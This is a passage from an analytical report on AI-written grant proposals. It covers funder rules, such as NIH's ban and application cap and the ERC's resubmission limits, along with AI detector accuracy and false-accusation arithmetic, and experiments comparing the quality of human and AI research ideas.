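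Publication is a crude measure of quality. Kusumegi and colleagues counted a paper posted from 2023 onwards as published if it had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024, so even the oldest papers had only about 18 months to get published. In fields with slow journals, many good papers would have counted as unpublished. The measure also reflects reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers dislike prose that sounds like ChatGPT, they may reject good work for its style, and the statistics would look the same as if the work were weak.

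Kusumegi and colleagues partly addressed the timing problem by repeating the analysis on all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, using reviewers' scores instead of publication. They found the same reversal, but it could still reflect reviewers' tastes, since the scores come from reviewers too.

The method also almost certainly misses AI text that authors have edited heavily, so the AI-assisted papers it catches probably come disproportionately from people who took less care. The reversal might therefore reflect unedited AI prose more than AI use in general. The result is still useful to reviewers, because long words and elaborate sentences used to be weak evidence in a paper's favour but no longer are in text that reads as though a model wrote it.

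### AI text in grant proposals

The main evidence on grant proposals themselves is the study by Qian and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026. It covers 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 public awards, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026).

The study estimates AI use by comparing word frequencies in recent abstracts with those in abstracts from 2021 and in GPT-3.5's rewrites of the 2021 abstracts. GPT-3.5 reduced each abstract to bullet points and expanded it again. Suppose a word appears in 1% of the original sentences, 5% of the rewritten sentences and 2% of the sentences in recent abstracts. A quarter of the recent sentences would then have to be AI-modified, because 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. The method does this for many words at once and finds the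 fraction that fits best. The estimate is rough for a single short abstract, and it misses anyone who developed an idea with a model and then wrote it up alone.

The researchers measured distinctiveness by using a program to represent each abstract's content as a list of numbers, then calculating its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. The study's most robust result was the link between AI text and lower distinctiveness, which held for both submissions and awards at both agencies, with or without restricting the comparison to proposals by the same investigator. This seems slightly at odds with Kusumegi and colleagues' finding that researchers who adopt AI cite more recent and less-cited work. Perhaps people read more widely with AI but still propose work closer to what the agency already funds.

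The result on funding is less secure. The difference of about 4 percentage points at NIH appeared only in comparisons between proposals by the same investigator. When Qian and colleagues compared proposals across investigators, adjusting for year, field and the amount requested, the link was about a third as strong and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Heavy users of AI may otherwise be less successful applicants, which would mask a real benefit. But comparing proposals by the same investigator can also mislead, because someone who rewrites a rejected application with AI also has the first reviewers' criticisms to work from, and might succeed for that reason. At NSF, neither comparison showed a clear link.

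NIH awards with high AI use led to about 5% more papers than awards with low AI use, again comparing the same investigators, but to no clear increase in hit papers (the 5% most cited in their field and year). For NSF awards, AI use had no clear link with the number of papers or hit papers. The awards started in 2023 or 2024 and the citation counts ended in November 2025, so it is too early to say much about influential work.

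These findings are all associations. Nobody assigned investigators at random to write with or without AI, and people choose when to use it for reasons that may also affect their results. We therefore can't conclude that AI made the ideas more conventional or helped anyone win a grant.

The difference between the agencies is hard to explain. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding—But at What Cost?* (2026) reports that it persisted when the researchers looked only at biomedical research, so subject alone doesn't account for it. Qian and colleagues suggest that NIH may favour incremental, clearly feasible projects, and that AI helps applicants fit that template. If so, some NIH applicants are gaining from good writing that doesn't reflect a better idea. AI may also have helped people explain sound projects more clearly, which would fit the extra papers equally well.

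### The arithmetic of quality compression

Quality compression lowers reliability in the same way as restricting a sample to strong proposals. Suppose the variance between proposals is 1 and the variance from noise, meaning reviewers' disagreements and errors, is 4. The reliability of one reviewer is then 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, at the low end of the realistic range. If AI halves the variance between proposals while noise stays the same, reliability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 4) = 0.11.

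Under the formula for averaging reviewers, the number of reviewers needed for a reliability of 0.5 is the noise divided by the variance between proposals. That is 4 / 1 = 4 before compression and 4 / 0.5 = 8 afterwards, so a funder would need twice as many reviewers per proposal to reach the same reliability. It would probably also be receiving more proposals.

| Variance between proposals | Reviewer noise | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of three | Reviewers needed for 0.5 |
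|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 4 |

The last row is included because clearer writing may also reduce noise, since some disagreement happens when one reviewer misunderstands a badly written paragraph and another doesn't. If the noise halved as well, reliability would stay the same. Assuming it would halve seems optimistic, since most disagreement in Forscher and colleagues' experiment came from reviewers' individual reactions to particular proposals, and clearer prose would prevent only some of those.

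Nobody has measured the compression of research proposals this way, but Cowgill and colleagues' pitches give a hint of how large it could be. When writers could use ChatGPT, the variance of evaluators' ratings fell by only 8%, from 1.58 to 1.45. But most of that variance was probably disagreement between evaluators. If differences between pitches made up a fifth of the original variance (about 0.32), and the whole drop came out of that part, it would have shrunk by about 40%, to 0.19. A funder could therefore lose a lot of information even if the overall spread of its scores hardly changed.

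### Merit or polish

Whether compression is bad depends on which variation is lost. Suppose half of the original variance of 1 reflected the merit of the research and the other half reflected polish unrelated to merit. AI could remove the polish half by making everyone equally fluent, or the merit half by making poor ideas sound as well thought out as good ones while leaving differences in style. The results below assume three reviewers, each with a noise of 4.

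| | Reliability of three reviewers | Correlation of average score with merit |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| AI removes differences in polish | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| AI removes visible differences in merit | 0.27 | 0 |

Agreement between reviewers falls by the same amount in both cases. Their scores become more valid in the first case, because part of what they used to agree about was irrelevant, but worthless in the second. A funder that monitored only agreement couldn't tell the two cases apart.

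Real cases will fall between the two, partly because polish and merit were never as separate as the example assumes. On Freelancer.com, workers who tailored their applications tended to do better work, so employers lost useful information when tailoring stopped taking effort. For researchers writing in a second language, much of the lost variation was probably in polish, and Cowgill and colleagues' result for writers from non-English-speaking countries suggests that judging them could even become easier. For research proposals in general, we don't know how much of the lost variation reflected polish and how much reflected merit. Finding out would require a measure of merit that doesn't depend on the writing, which blind comparisons of research ideas try to provide.

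## Setting rules on AI use and the limits of AI detectors

Reviewers can learn less from good writing than they used to, so a funder might try to keep applicants from writing with AI, or at least find out who did. It has to set its rules for applicants before review starts. It can ban AI-written proposals, ask applicants to disclose AI use, or permit AI use within limits. It can also cap the number of applications, regardless of how they were written.

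### What funders tell applicants

NIH comes closest to banning AI-written applications. Under its policy notice, NIH (2025) does not accept an application as the applicant's original idea if AI substantially developed all or any section of it. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) adds that the agency will not consider such applications. Researchers may still use AI for limited parts of the work. If NIH detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, disallow costs or terminate the grant. Neither document defines "substantially developed".

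The National Science Foundation (NSF) asks for much less. Its *Notice to Research Community* (2023) encourages applicants to say whether and how they used generative AI, but doesn't require it. Applicants are responsible for the accuracy and authenticity of everything they submit. According to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*, NSF's definition of research misconduct has explicitly covered fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed with AI tools since December 2025.

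Other US agencies have different policies. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH, 2025) requires applicants to mark any AI-generated text with a footnote or marginal note, and may declare an application ineligible if they don't. The Department of Energy has no department-wide ban or disclosure rule, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *AI Usage in Proposals*.

British funders allow many uses of AI. Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*, which seven organisations including UK Research and Innovation revised in June 2026, lets applicants use AI to translate, improve their English, write an abstract, and help generate ideas and hypotheses. Applicants must not use it to generate a whole application, or a section of one, "without human involvement". The funders describe acknowledging AI output as best practice, and each may set stricter rules. A researcher who carefully revises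 a methods section drafted by a model seems to be within the British rules, but would be taking a risk at NIH.

### Limiting the number of applications

NIH's notice also limits each principal investigator to six applications per calendar year. The agency had evidence that AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. According to NIH, only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024.

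The cap therefore can't reduce the total much. If 1,000 people apply and the 13 who exceed the limit send ten applications each, the cap removes 52 of at least 1,117 applications, which is less than 5%. The cap is mainly useful as a precaution in case sending 40 applications becomes normal.

The European Research Council (ERC) tried a limit that would have affected far more people. In *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding*, ERC president Leptin (2026) wrote that review panels used to handle 50 to 150 proposals each and that some now had more than 250. Urging researchers to wait until their ideas were mature had not helped enough. On 16 April 2026 the ERC announced that it would add a year to the waiting period for applicants who fail at the first stage. Applicants graded B would have missed two annual rounds instead of one, and those graded C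 three instead of two.

More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter in protest, according to The Transmitter's *European Research Council backtracks on stricter grant resubmission rules*. They argued that longer waits would hurt early-career researchers and favour safe proposals over bold ones (Times Higher Education, *More than 1,000 scientists urge ERC to reverse resubmission rule*, 2026). On 29 April, the ERC dropped the extra year for its Starting, Consolidator, Advanced and Plus grants (ERC, 2026). It kept wider restrictions only for Synergy Grants, which go to groups of investigators.

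UKRO's *The ERC releases its 2027 Work Programme* reports that the final programme kept a separate limit on how many proposals one researcher may submit. ERC (2026) had set that limit at one in the April plan. It did not prevent that autumn's surge in Starting Grant applications, because it does not restrict how many people apply.

Leptin does not mention AI, but caps and waiting periods are easy to enforce whether or not applicants used AI, because the funder only has to count names, not work out who wrote a text. The annual cap seems fairer than the waiting period. A waiting period depends on a grade, and reviewers agree so little that some of the people it shuts out would have got a better grade from another panel.

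### How good detectors have become

A ban, by contrast, requires someone to identify the proposals that break it. NIH says it uses the latest technology for this. An AI detector is software that estimates whether a model wrote a text. Developers usually train it on texts of known origin so that it learns which patterns of wording are more common in AI text. According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), the commercial detector Pangram divides a text into segments, assigns each a probability of being AI-written, and then produces an overall score and label. The user or the developer picks the score above which a text counts as AI-written. With a higher threshold, the detector flags fewer human texts but misses more AI ones.

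Early AI detectors were unreliable. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because it was too inaccurate. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that detectors were biased against non-native English writers. People still cite these failures, but detectors have changed a great deal since.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero, another commercial detector, on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged virtually none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT. They also found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often than others. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period when almost all text should be human-written.

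*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) is the most thorough recent test of AI detectors. On a collection of 36,427 documents, Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon each caught about 97% of the texts that were entirely AI-written. Gemini is a general-purpose Google model that was just prompted to say who wrote each text. Of 9,687 English texts known to be written by people, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works at Pangram, but general-purpose models did equally well, so it is hard to dismiss the findings for that reason.

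Detectors still do worse in some conditions. Pangram 4 caught only about 71% of AI texts in languages other than English. In 2025, older versions of Pangram and GPTZero gave different results for 118 of 1,000 newspaper articles, and in 108 of those cases Pangram labelled the article AI-written while GPTZero labelled it human. False positives on recent writing are also hard to measure, because nobody knows for sure whether a person or an AI wrote it. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, but some of the flagged articles may have been AI-written.

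### Text that a person wrote and a model revised

Most of the remaining difficulty is with text that combines human and AI writing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 642 published abstracts to improve the prose. Pangram flagged none of the originals from 2013–15 but 64% of their rewrites. For abstracts from 2023–25, it flagged 15% of the originals and 80% of the rewrites. GPTZero flagged fewer of the rewrites, 38% of the older ones and 49% of the newer ones.

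Karr and colleagues conclude that detectors penalize acceptable editing. That conclusion seems a little too harsh. The model was told to make at least some changes and could go well beyond grammar, so much of the wording may well have been its own. A detector can correctly flag such wording as AI-written even if the researcher did nothing wrong.

The 15% figure is also ambiguous. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of recent chemistry abstracts, and Karr and colleagues point out that texts with long and academic words tend to get higher scores. But theologians also used long words in 2013, and Pangram flagged none of their older abstracts. Most of the recent flags probably reflect real AI use, unless people have started to write more like AI models.

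Whether a text written by a person and a model together counts as AI-written depends on the definition. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write more than 350 texts, most of them with a model, and recorded every edit and every request to the model. Detectors often did well only under particular definitions of AI-generated text. One definition, for example, measures the share of a document's words that came from a model, while another classifies each sentence by what the writer wanted the model to do. A single text can therefore break a rule based on one definition and comply with a rule based on another. A funder that bans "substantially developed" text without defining it leaves the decision to whoever set the detector's threshold.

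NIH's stated concern is original ideas, which a detector of AI prose doesn't measure. Desai and colleagues also tested whether models can identify whether a person or an AI came up with the ideas in a text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so correctly for 97% of a sample of 860 documents. The most important case for an originality rule is an AI idea that a person writes up in their own words. Fable got 98% of those right, but five other leading models got between 30% and 80%. The test texts for that case were stories. A research idea often grows out of a long exchange between a person and a model, so it may not have a clear origin.

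Detectors can also be evaded, so a funder that relies on them may flag honest researchers who edited with AI and miss people who set out to cheat.

### How many accusations would be false

A funder without a detector depends on its reviewers to spot AI-written proposals. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, asked four scientists to say whether each of 32 one-page proposals came from a person or a model. The scientists recognised 79% of the AI-written proposals but mistook 28% of the human ones for AI-written.

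Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals, of which 300 are AI-written, and its reviewers are about as good as these four.

correct accusations = 300 × 0.79 = 237

false accusations = 700 × 0.28 = 196

share of accusations that are false = 196 / (237 + 196) ≈ 45%

The reviewers would miss 63 AI-written proposals, and nearly half of the people they accused would have written their own. Human proposals outnumber AI ones by more than two to one, so even a moderate error rate produces many false accusations. If only 50 of the 1,000 were AI-written, 87% of accusations would be false. These figures are rough because the 72% comes from only eight human-written proposals and the four reviewers' individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. In a laboratory with forty pitches, twelve of them AI-written, equally accurate reviewers would correctly suspect about nine people and wrongly suspect about eight.

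The same calculation gives very different results for a good detector. The table shows results for several false positive rates, assuming the detector catches 97% of AI-written proposals, as in Desai and colleagues' test. They measured the 0.01% rate for Gemini on trusted human text. The 0.5% and 5% rates are the lowest and highest shares of the recent news articles that the general-purpose models flagged but Pangram had classified as human.

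| Who judges 1,000 proposals, 300 of them AI-written | Human texts flagged | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers in the physics study | 28% | 237 | 196 | 45% |
| Detector, best case | 0.01% | 291 | 0.07 | 0.02% |
| Detector, cautious case | 0.5% | 291 | 3.5 | 1.2% |
| Detector, pessimistic case | 5% | 291 | 35 | 11% |

In the best case, the funder would make one false accusation in about fourteen such rounds. A detector like that would be hard to dismiss as too unreliable to use, and the case against reviewers acting on their hunches is much stronger.

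But the table assumes that every proposal is either human or AI-written. Suppose that 200 of the 700 human authors had a model polish their text, which the funder allows, and that the detector flags 64% of those, as Pangram did with the older abstracts. It would flag 128 people who had followed the rules, alongside the 291 who hadn't. About 31% of accusations would then be unfair, even though a model had worked on nearly all the flagged proposals. A detector that reports lightly edited text separately would lead to fewer unfair accusations, and polishing a long proposal may leave fewer traces than rewriting an abstract. Still, a funder should ask an applicant for an explanation before acting on a flag. Karr and colleagues suggest looking at drafts, revision histories and what the applicant disclosed.

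### Estimating the total without accusing anyone

A method can be too inaccurate to judge one applicant and still give a good estimate for all of them together. The reviewers in the example flagged 433 of 1,000 proposals, or 43.3%. If the funder knows how often they are wrong, it can correct for that:

share AI-written = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (share of AI texts caught − false positive rate)

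= (0.433 − 0.28) / (0.79 − 0.28) = 0.30

The estimate is exactly right, even though 45% of the individual accusations were false. In practice, chance would shift the estimate by a few percentage points, and it would be wrong if the error rates changed. A funder could check its false positive rate by having reviewers judge some proposals from before 2022.

In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues made this kind of estimate for 1.1 million papers. Like Qian and colleagues, they used word frequencies. On test sets with a known share of AI-modified text, their estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points. They estimated that a model had modified 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts by September 2024. For November 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected the abstracts, the method gave 2.4%. An error of that size hardly matters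 to someone following the trend, and the method does not classify individual papers.

Funders could publish such estimates every year. They would learn whether AI use was rising, in which fields, and whether a new rule had had any effect, without asking any applicant to defend their writing.

### Is a ban worth having?

NIH says its rule is meant to protect originality and fairness and to reduce the strain on its reviewers. It also warns that AI can introduce plagiarism and invented citations. Another argument, about accountability, is that someone who didn't write the methods section may not understand it well enough to carry out the work. In Times Higher Education, Rees and Wilsdon reply that bans are "impossible to enforce" and an inadequate response.

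That claim was too strong even in April 2026, and it is more so now that detectors rarely miss entirely AI-written text. It remains true of AI-drafted text that a person has reworked, and largely true of AI ideas that a person has written up. A precisely defined ban on applications that a model wrote from start to finish could probably be enforced against careless applicants. The British rule against generating text "without human involvement" is also hard to enforce, but for the opposite reason to NIH's, because almost any applicant can claim to have been involved.

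From 2023, the master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied required applicants to sign a statement that they hadn't used generative AI, but it never ran a detector to check. By 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as mainly AI-written. Applicants with such essays were still less likely to get in than comparable applicants, by an estimated 1.5 percentage points per essay.

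Readers' suspicions may explain part of that penalty. In an experiment, admissions officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected of being AI-written, even after Isley and colleagues accounted for the essays' quality and whether GPTZero classified them as AI-written. GPTZero flagged only about 68% of the essays the officers suspected. Without formal checks, some applicants who had obeyed the ban probably received lower marks because readers wrongly suspected them of using AI.

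The same suspicion makes disclosure rules less useful, because applicants who disclose AI use give reviewers a reason to mark them down. NEH says it wants disclosures so that it can track how applicants use AI, which a funder can do with a form that reviewers never see. A laboratory that wants AI systems to propose alignment research has no use for a ban, but it needs such a form more than most funders do, because it has to know which model produced which idea.

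Most of what a ban is meant to achieve can be done more directly. A cap on submissions limits their volume. NSF's approach holds applicants responsible for invented citations, whether a person or an AI invented them. Reviewers can judge originality by comparing the idea with earlier work. A ban might also bring back some of the effort that used to make a good proposal informative, but only if most applicants obeyed it.

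Even a perfect detector would be of limited help in choosing good proposals. Suppose 300 of 1,000 proposals are AI-written, the detector identifies all of them, and 10% of proposals deserve funding whoever wrote them. Rejecting the 300 would lose 30 of the 100 good proposals, and the remaining 700 would be no better on average than before. Reviewers would have less to read, but discarding 300 proposals at random would do the same. If only 5% of the AI-written proposals were good, and still 10% of the others, rejecting the AI-written ones would raise the share of good proposals from 8.5% to 10%, a small improvement for the loss of 15 good projects.

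A detector would be a useful filter if nearly all AI-written proposals were bad, but the small and mixed differences Qian and colleagues found don't suggest they are.

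## Judging the idea rather than the text

Reviewers have to assess the idea itself whether or not they have a detector for AI-written text. Several experiments have tried to separate the idea from the writing, either by having people and models write up the same idea or by putting all the ideas into the same style.

### The same projects planned by people and by models

Liu and colleagues, whose four reviewers provided the error rates for calculating false accusations, also compared the quality of human and AI plans. Experts outlined eight research projects in physics, astrophysics and cosmology. For each one, a graduate student or postdoc working on the topic wrote a one-page plan. Students from outside the topic gave the same title, background and goal to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and used each model's first answer unchanged. This produced 8 human plans and 24 AI-drafted ones.

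Every plan had the same four headings, with a method of at most five steps in under 300 words. ChatGPT corrected the grammar of the human plans and was told to change as little as possible. Four scientists then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 on four aspects, without knowing who had written them. Two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, did the same.

| Aspect | Scientists: human plans | Scientists: AI-drafted plans | AI reviewers: human plans | AI reviewers: AI-drafted plans |
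|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 3.69 | 3.77 | 3.75 | 4.92 |
| Suitability of methods | 3.72 | 3.46 | 3.94 | 4.61 |
| Planning of tools and resources | 3.38 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risks | 3.31 | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.88 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.51 | 3.53 | 4.44 |

The scientists gave the AI-drafted and human plans almost identical average scores. The AI reviewers scored the AI-drafted plans nearly a point higher than the human ones, which matters for anyone who wants to use AI models as reviewers. The scientists preferred the human plans most clearly on the suitability of the methods, probably the aspect that depends most on knowing the science. But with only eight human plans, this 0.26-point difference could easily be chance.

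The average scores were equal, but the results differed widely between projects. The scientists preferred the human plan in five of the eight, and the AI-drafted plans did best where the human plan was weak. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI plans' lead over it. However, the human score enters both quantities, so given the spread of scores in the experiment, the correlation would be about −0.9 even if the quality of the human and AI plans were unrelated.

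The scientists guessed that an AI had written a plan if it looked "too clean", had a tight five-step structure, cited nothing, set round-number deadlines or listed irrelevant tools. They guessed that a human had written it if it cited particular papers, used odd jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs", said "we" or kept to a modest scope. They applied these cues inconsistently, and one reviewer guessed AI partly because they had "already selected two humans". The five-step structure was a poor cue because the template allowed up to five steps. Some of the other cues are more useful for judging the plan than for guessing its author, since an irrelevant tool is a flaw whether a human or an AI included it.

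The near-tie is weak evidence that models plan as well as experts. The average for the human plans has a standard error of about 0.2, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of a few tenths of a point. The four scientists also co-authored the study and often disagreed. A one-page plan has no room for preliminary results or a detailed design. The models date from mid-2025, and current ones may well do better. Most importantly, every idea came from a human expert, so the experiment did not test the quality of AI ideas.

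### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared human and AI research ideas directly. They paid 49 natural language processing researchers to write one idea each, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same seven topics, all about better ways to prompt a language model. A model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and in a small test experts could no longer tell the human proposals from the AI ones.

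Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals. On a ten-point scale, they gave the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but neither difference was statistically significant.

The experiment compared typical human ideas with a model's top picks from a large pool. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it around the top 43% of their past ideas. The agent generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and submitted the ones it ranked highest. A funder will often face the same comparison, since an applicant with an agent can also generate thousands of ideas and submit one.

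Reviewers found these ideas hard to judge. When half of the reviewers picked out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with them 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 72% for papers about language models at the ICLR 2024 conference, where reviewers could see results. Overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85) but barely with feasibility (0.10).

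Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested the ideas by having 43 researchers carry them out. The study randomly assigned each researcher one idea from the topics they had chosen. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 an AI idea, without being told which. They had three months, worked 103 hours on average, and could change experimental details but not the core method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews.

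| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. After execution, the AI ideas also scored lower on all four, but with 43 projects those differences were not statistically significant. So the experiment shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the AI ideas were worse. Scores before execution were mostly poor predictors of scores afterwards. For the AI ideas, higher excitement scores before execution were correlated with somewhat lower excitement scores afterwards.

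Chance may have exaggerated the drop. The AI ideas in this experiment initially averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for AI ideas in the full 2024 study, while the human ideas started a little below their average. Scores that are high partly by luck tend to fall when measured again. If luck explains all of this difference in starting scores, the AI ideas lost about 1.1 points more in effectiveness than the human ideas, rather than 1.8, which is still a large gap. Researchers working on human ideas also spent more time on them, 113 hours compared with 94, although reviewers rated the code quality the same.

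Reviewers noticed some weaknesses almost only after the projects were finished, such as missing comparisons with existing methods, heavy computing requirements, and results that might not hold elsewhere. Above all, they could then see whether the method worked, which reviewers of the bare ideas had often assumed. One of these reviewers wrote that an idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough".

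Reviewers in 2024 had already complained of other weaknesses, saying that AI ideas were vague about implementation, used unsuitable datasets and needed too many resources. Six of the 24 AI ideas called for people to rate the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. In one case, the planned ratings by native speakers were a main reason reviewers had been excited about the idea. But leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusions.

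### Tests with newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old. The newer studies below tested stronger models, but none repeats the full design, in which people carry out both human and AI ideas and others judge the results blind.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, come closest. They had models such as Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5 propose ideas, write the code and run the experiments on two problems where a single number measures success. Over ten rounds, each model saw how earlier ideas had done and proposed new ones. On the first problem, training a small language model to a fixed standard, the best AI recipe cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, while the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. On the second, improving a model's mathematical reasoning, the best AI recipe raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8%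 achieved by the best student in a Stanford course.

To reach that result, each model tested 500 ideas on one problem and 800 on the other. This is practical when the test is short and automatic, because nobody has to judge the ideas in advance. Most funders have no such test, and people choosing between alignment proposals often don't even have an agreed metric to improve. When the researchers instead trained a model to propose better ideas, using experimental results as the reward, its average idea improved but its best ones did not. The model had converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement.

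*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose the same research as people. Agents based on six models received the literature in four areas of computing up to the end of 2025, and their more than 90,000 proposals were compared with papers that researchers published in 2026. The proposals often shared a paper's problem and motivation but much less often its approach or research plan. On a combined measure, the proposals overlapped with the human papers only 18% as much as the human papers overlapped with each other.

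When experts compared proposals and papers blind, they gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper, though an unusual proposal might still be a good one that nobody has thought of. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. This comparison favours people, because they wrote their papers already knowing that their approach worked. The models also included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the best current models may do better.

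In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) reports that AI-generated research trailed human research by 2.23 standard deviations in idea quality and by 0.90 in execution. Together with the *IdeaTaste* results, this suggests that models newer than those of 2024 still produce weak ideas, even though their plans and prose have become hard to tell from an expert's.

Experts have biases about ideas too. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers. The scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated those as less novel. They also cared more about whether a hypothesis was probably true than whether it was new.

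Reviewers in the 2024 study seemed to care mostly about novelty and excitement. One possible reason for the difference is that Bao and colleagues asked scientists which ideas they would adopt themselves, whereas a reviewer can recommend an exciting idea without having to spend three months on it. Asking reviewers whether they would put their own time into a project might therefore make them think harder about whether it will work, but it could also make them favour projects like their own.

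### Old methods under new names

An idea can also seem new because its wording is new. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-generated research documents had copied earlier work, and to look for the source. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 newly generated proposals from a version of the 2024 study's agent, and 14 examples that earlier researchers had published to show what their systems could do.

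The experts found that the method in 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either matched one or two earlier papers step by step or took a significant part from two or three. The earlier papers' authors confirmed all 12. The share was 36% when cases where those authors could not be reached were also counted.

One of the 12, an example proposal from the 2024 study, described a method for estimating how confident a language model is in its answers. The method followed a 2023 paper throughout but used different terms, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". Reviewers in 2024 had given the proposal an average overall score of 6, well above the average of 4.68 for human-written proposals. The reviewers weren't careless, since 80 of the 298 reviews in that study linked to earlier papers to explain why an idea was not new, but they hadn't searched specifically for a paper that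 matched the proposal.

Gupta and Pruthi's instructions may have led the experts to see copying where there was only similarity. In four cases, an earlier paper's authors lowered the experts' score by two or more points out of five. People also reuse methods without credit, and Gupta and Pruthi didn't have anyone search human proposals in the same way, so we don't know whether models do it more often.

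The hard part of catching a copied idea is finding the earlier paper. Gupta and Pruthi had a model disguise the methods of 480 papers as new proposals and tested whether software could detect the copying. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received both the proposal and its source, each recognised the copy about 89% of the time. When they had to search for the source first, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 69% and Claude's to 51%. Dividing each model's second rate by its first suggests that the search found the right paper about 77% of the time for GPT-4o and 58% for Claude. The plagiarism checker Turnitin and the academic search tool OpenScholar caught none of a sample of 36 proposals. Search tools have probably improved since, but these were easy cases, each copied from a single paper.

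A search for prior work therefore shouldn't rely on the proposal's own vocabulary. The reader can first restate the method in plain words, saying what goes in, what happens to it and what comes out, and then search for that description and for terms other fields might use. The reader then needs to compare the closest papers with the proposal step by step, because new names can hide a similarity from someone who only skims. Applicants can do much of this work. If they have to name the nearest earlier paper and explain what they would do differently, the reader can start by checking that paper. A match isn't necessarily a reason to reject the proposal, since an old method may be worth trying on a new problem, and the reader can take the earlier results into account.

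### More ideas than anyone can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, though 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI output. 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. The survey recruited through online panels, so it may have included too many frequent AI users, and it relied on scientists' own impressions.

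Scientists seem to give AI only part of the job of coming up with ideas. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to propose directions to explore, but they usually supplied the specific research question themselves and asked for help refining it.

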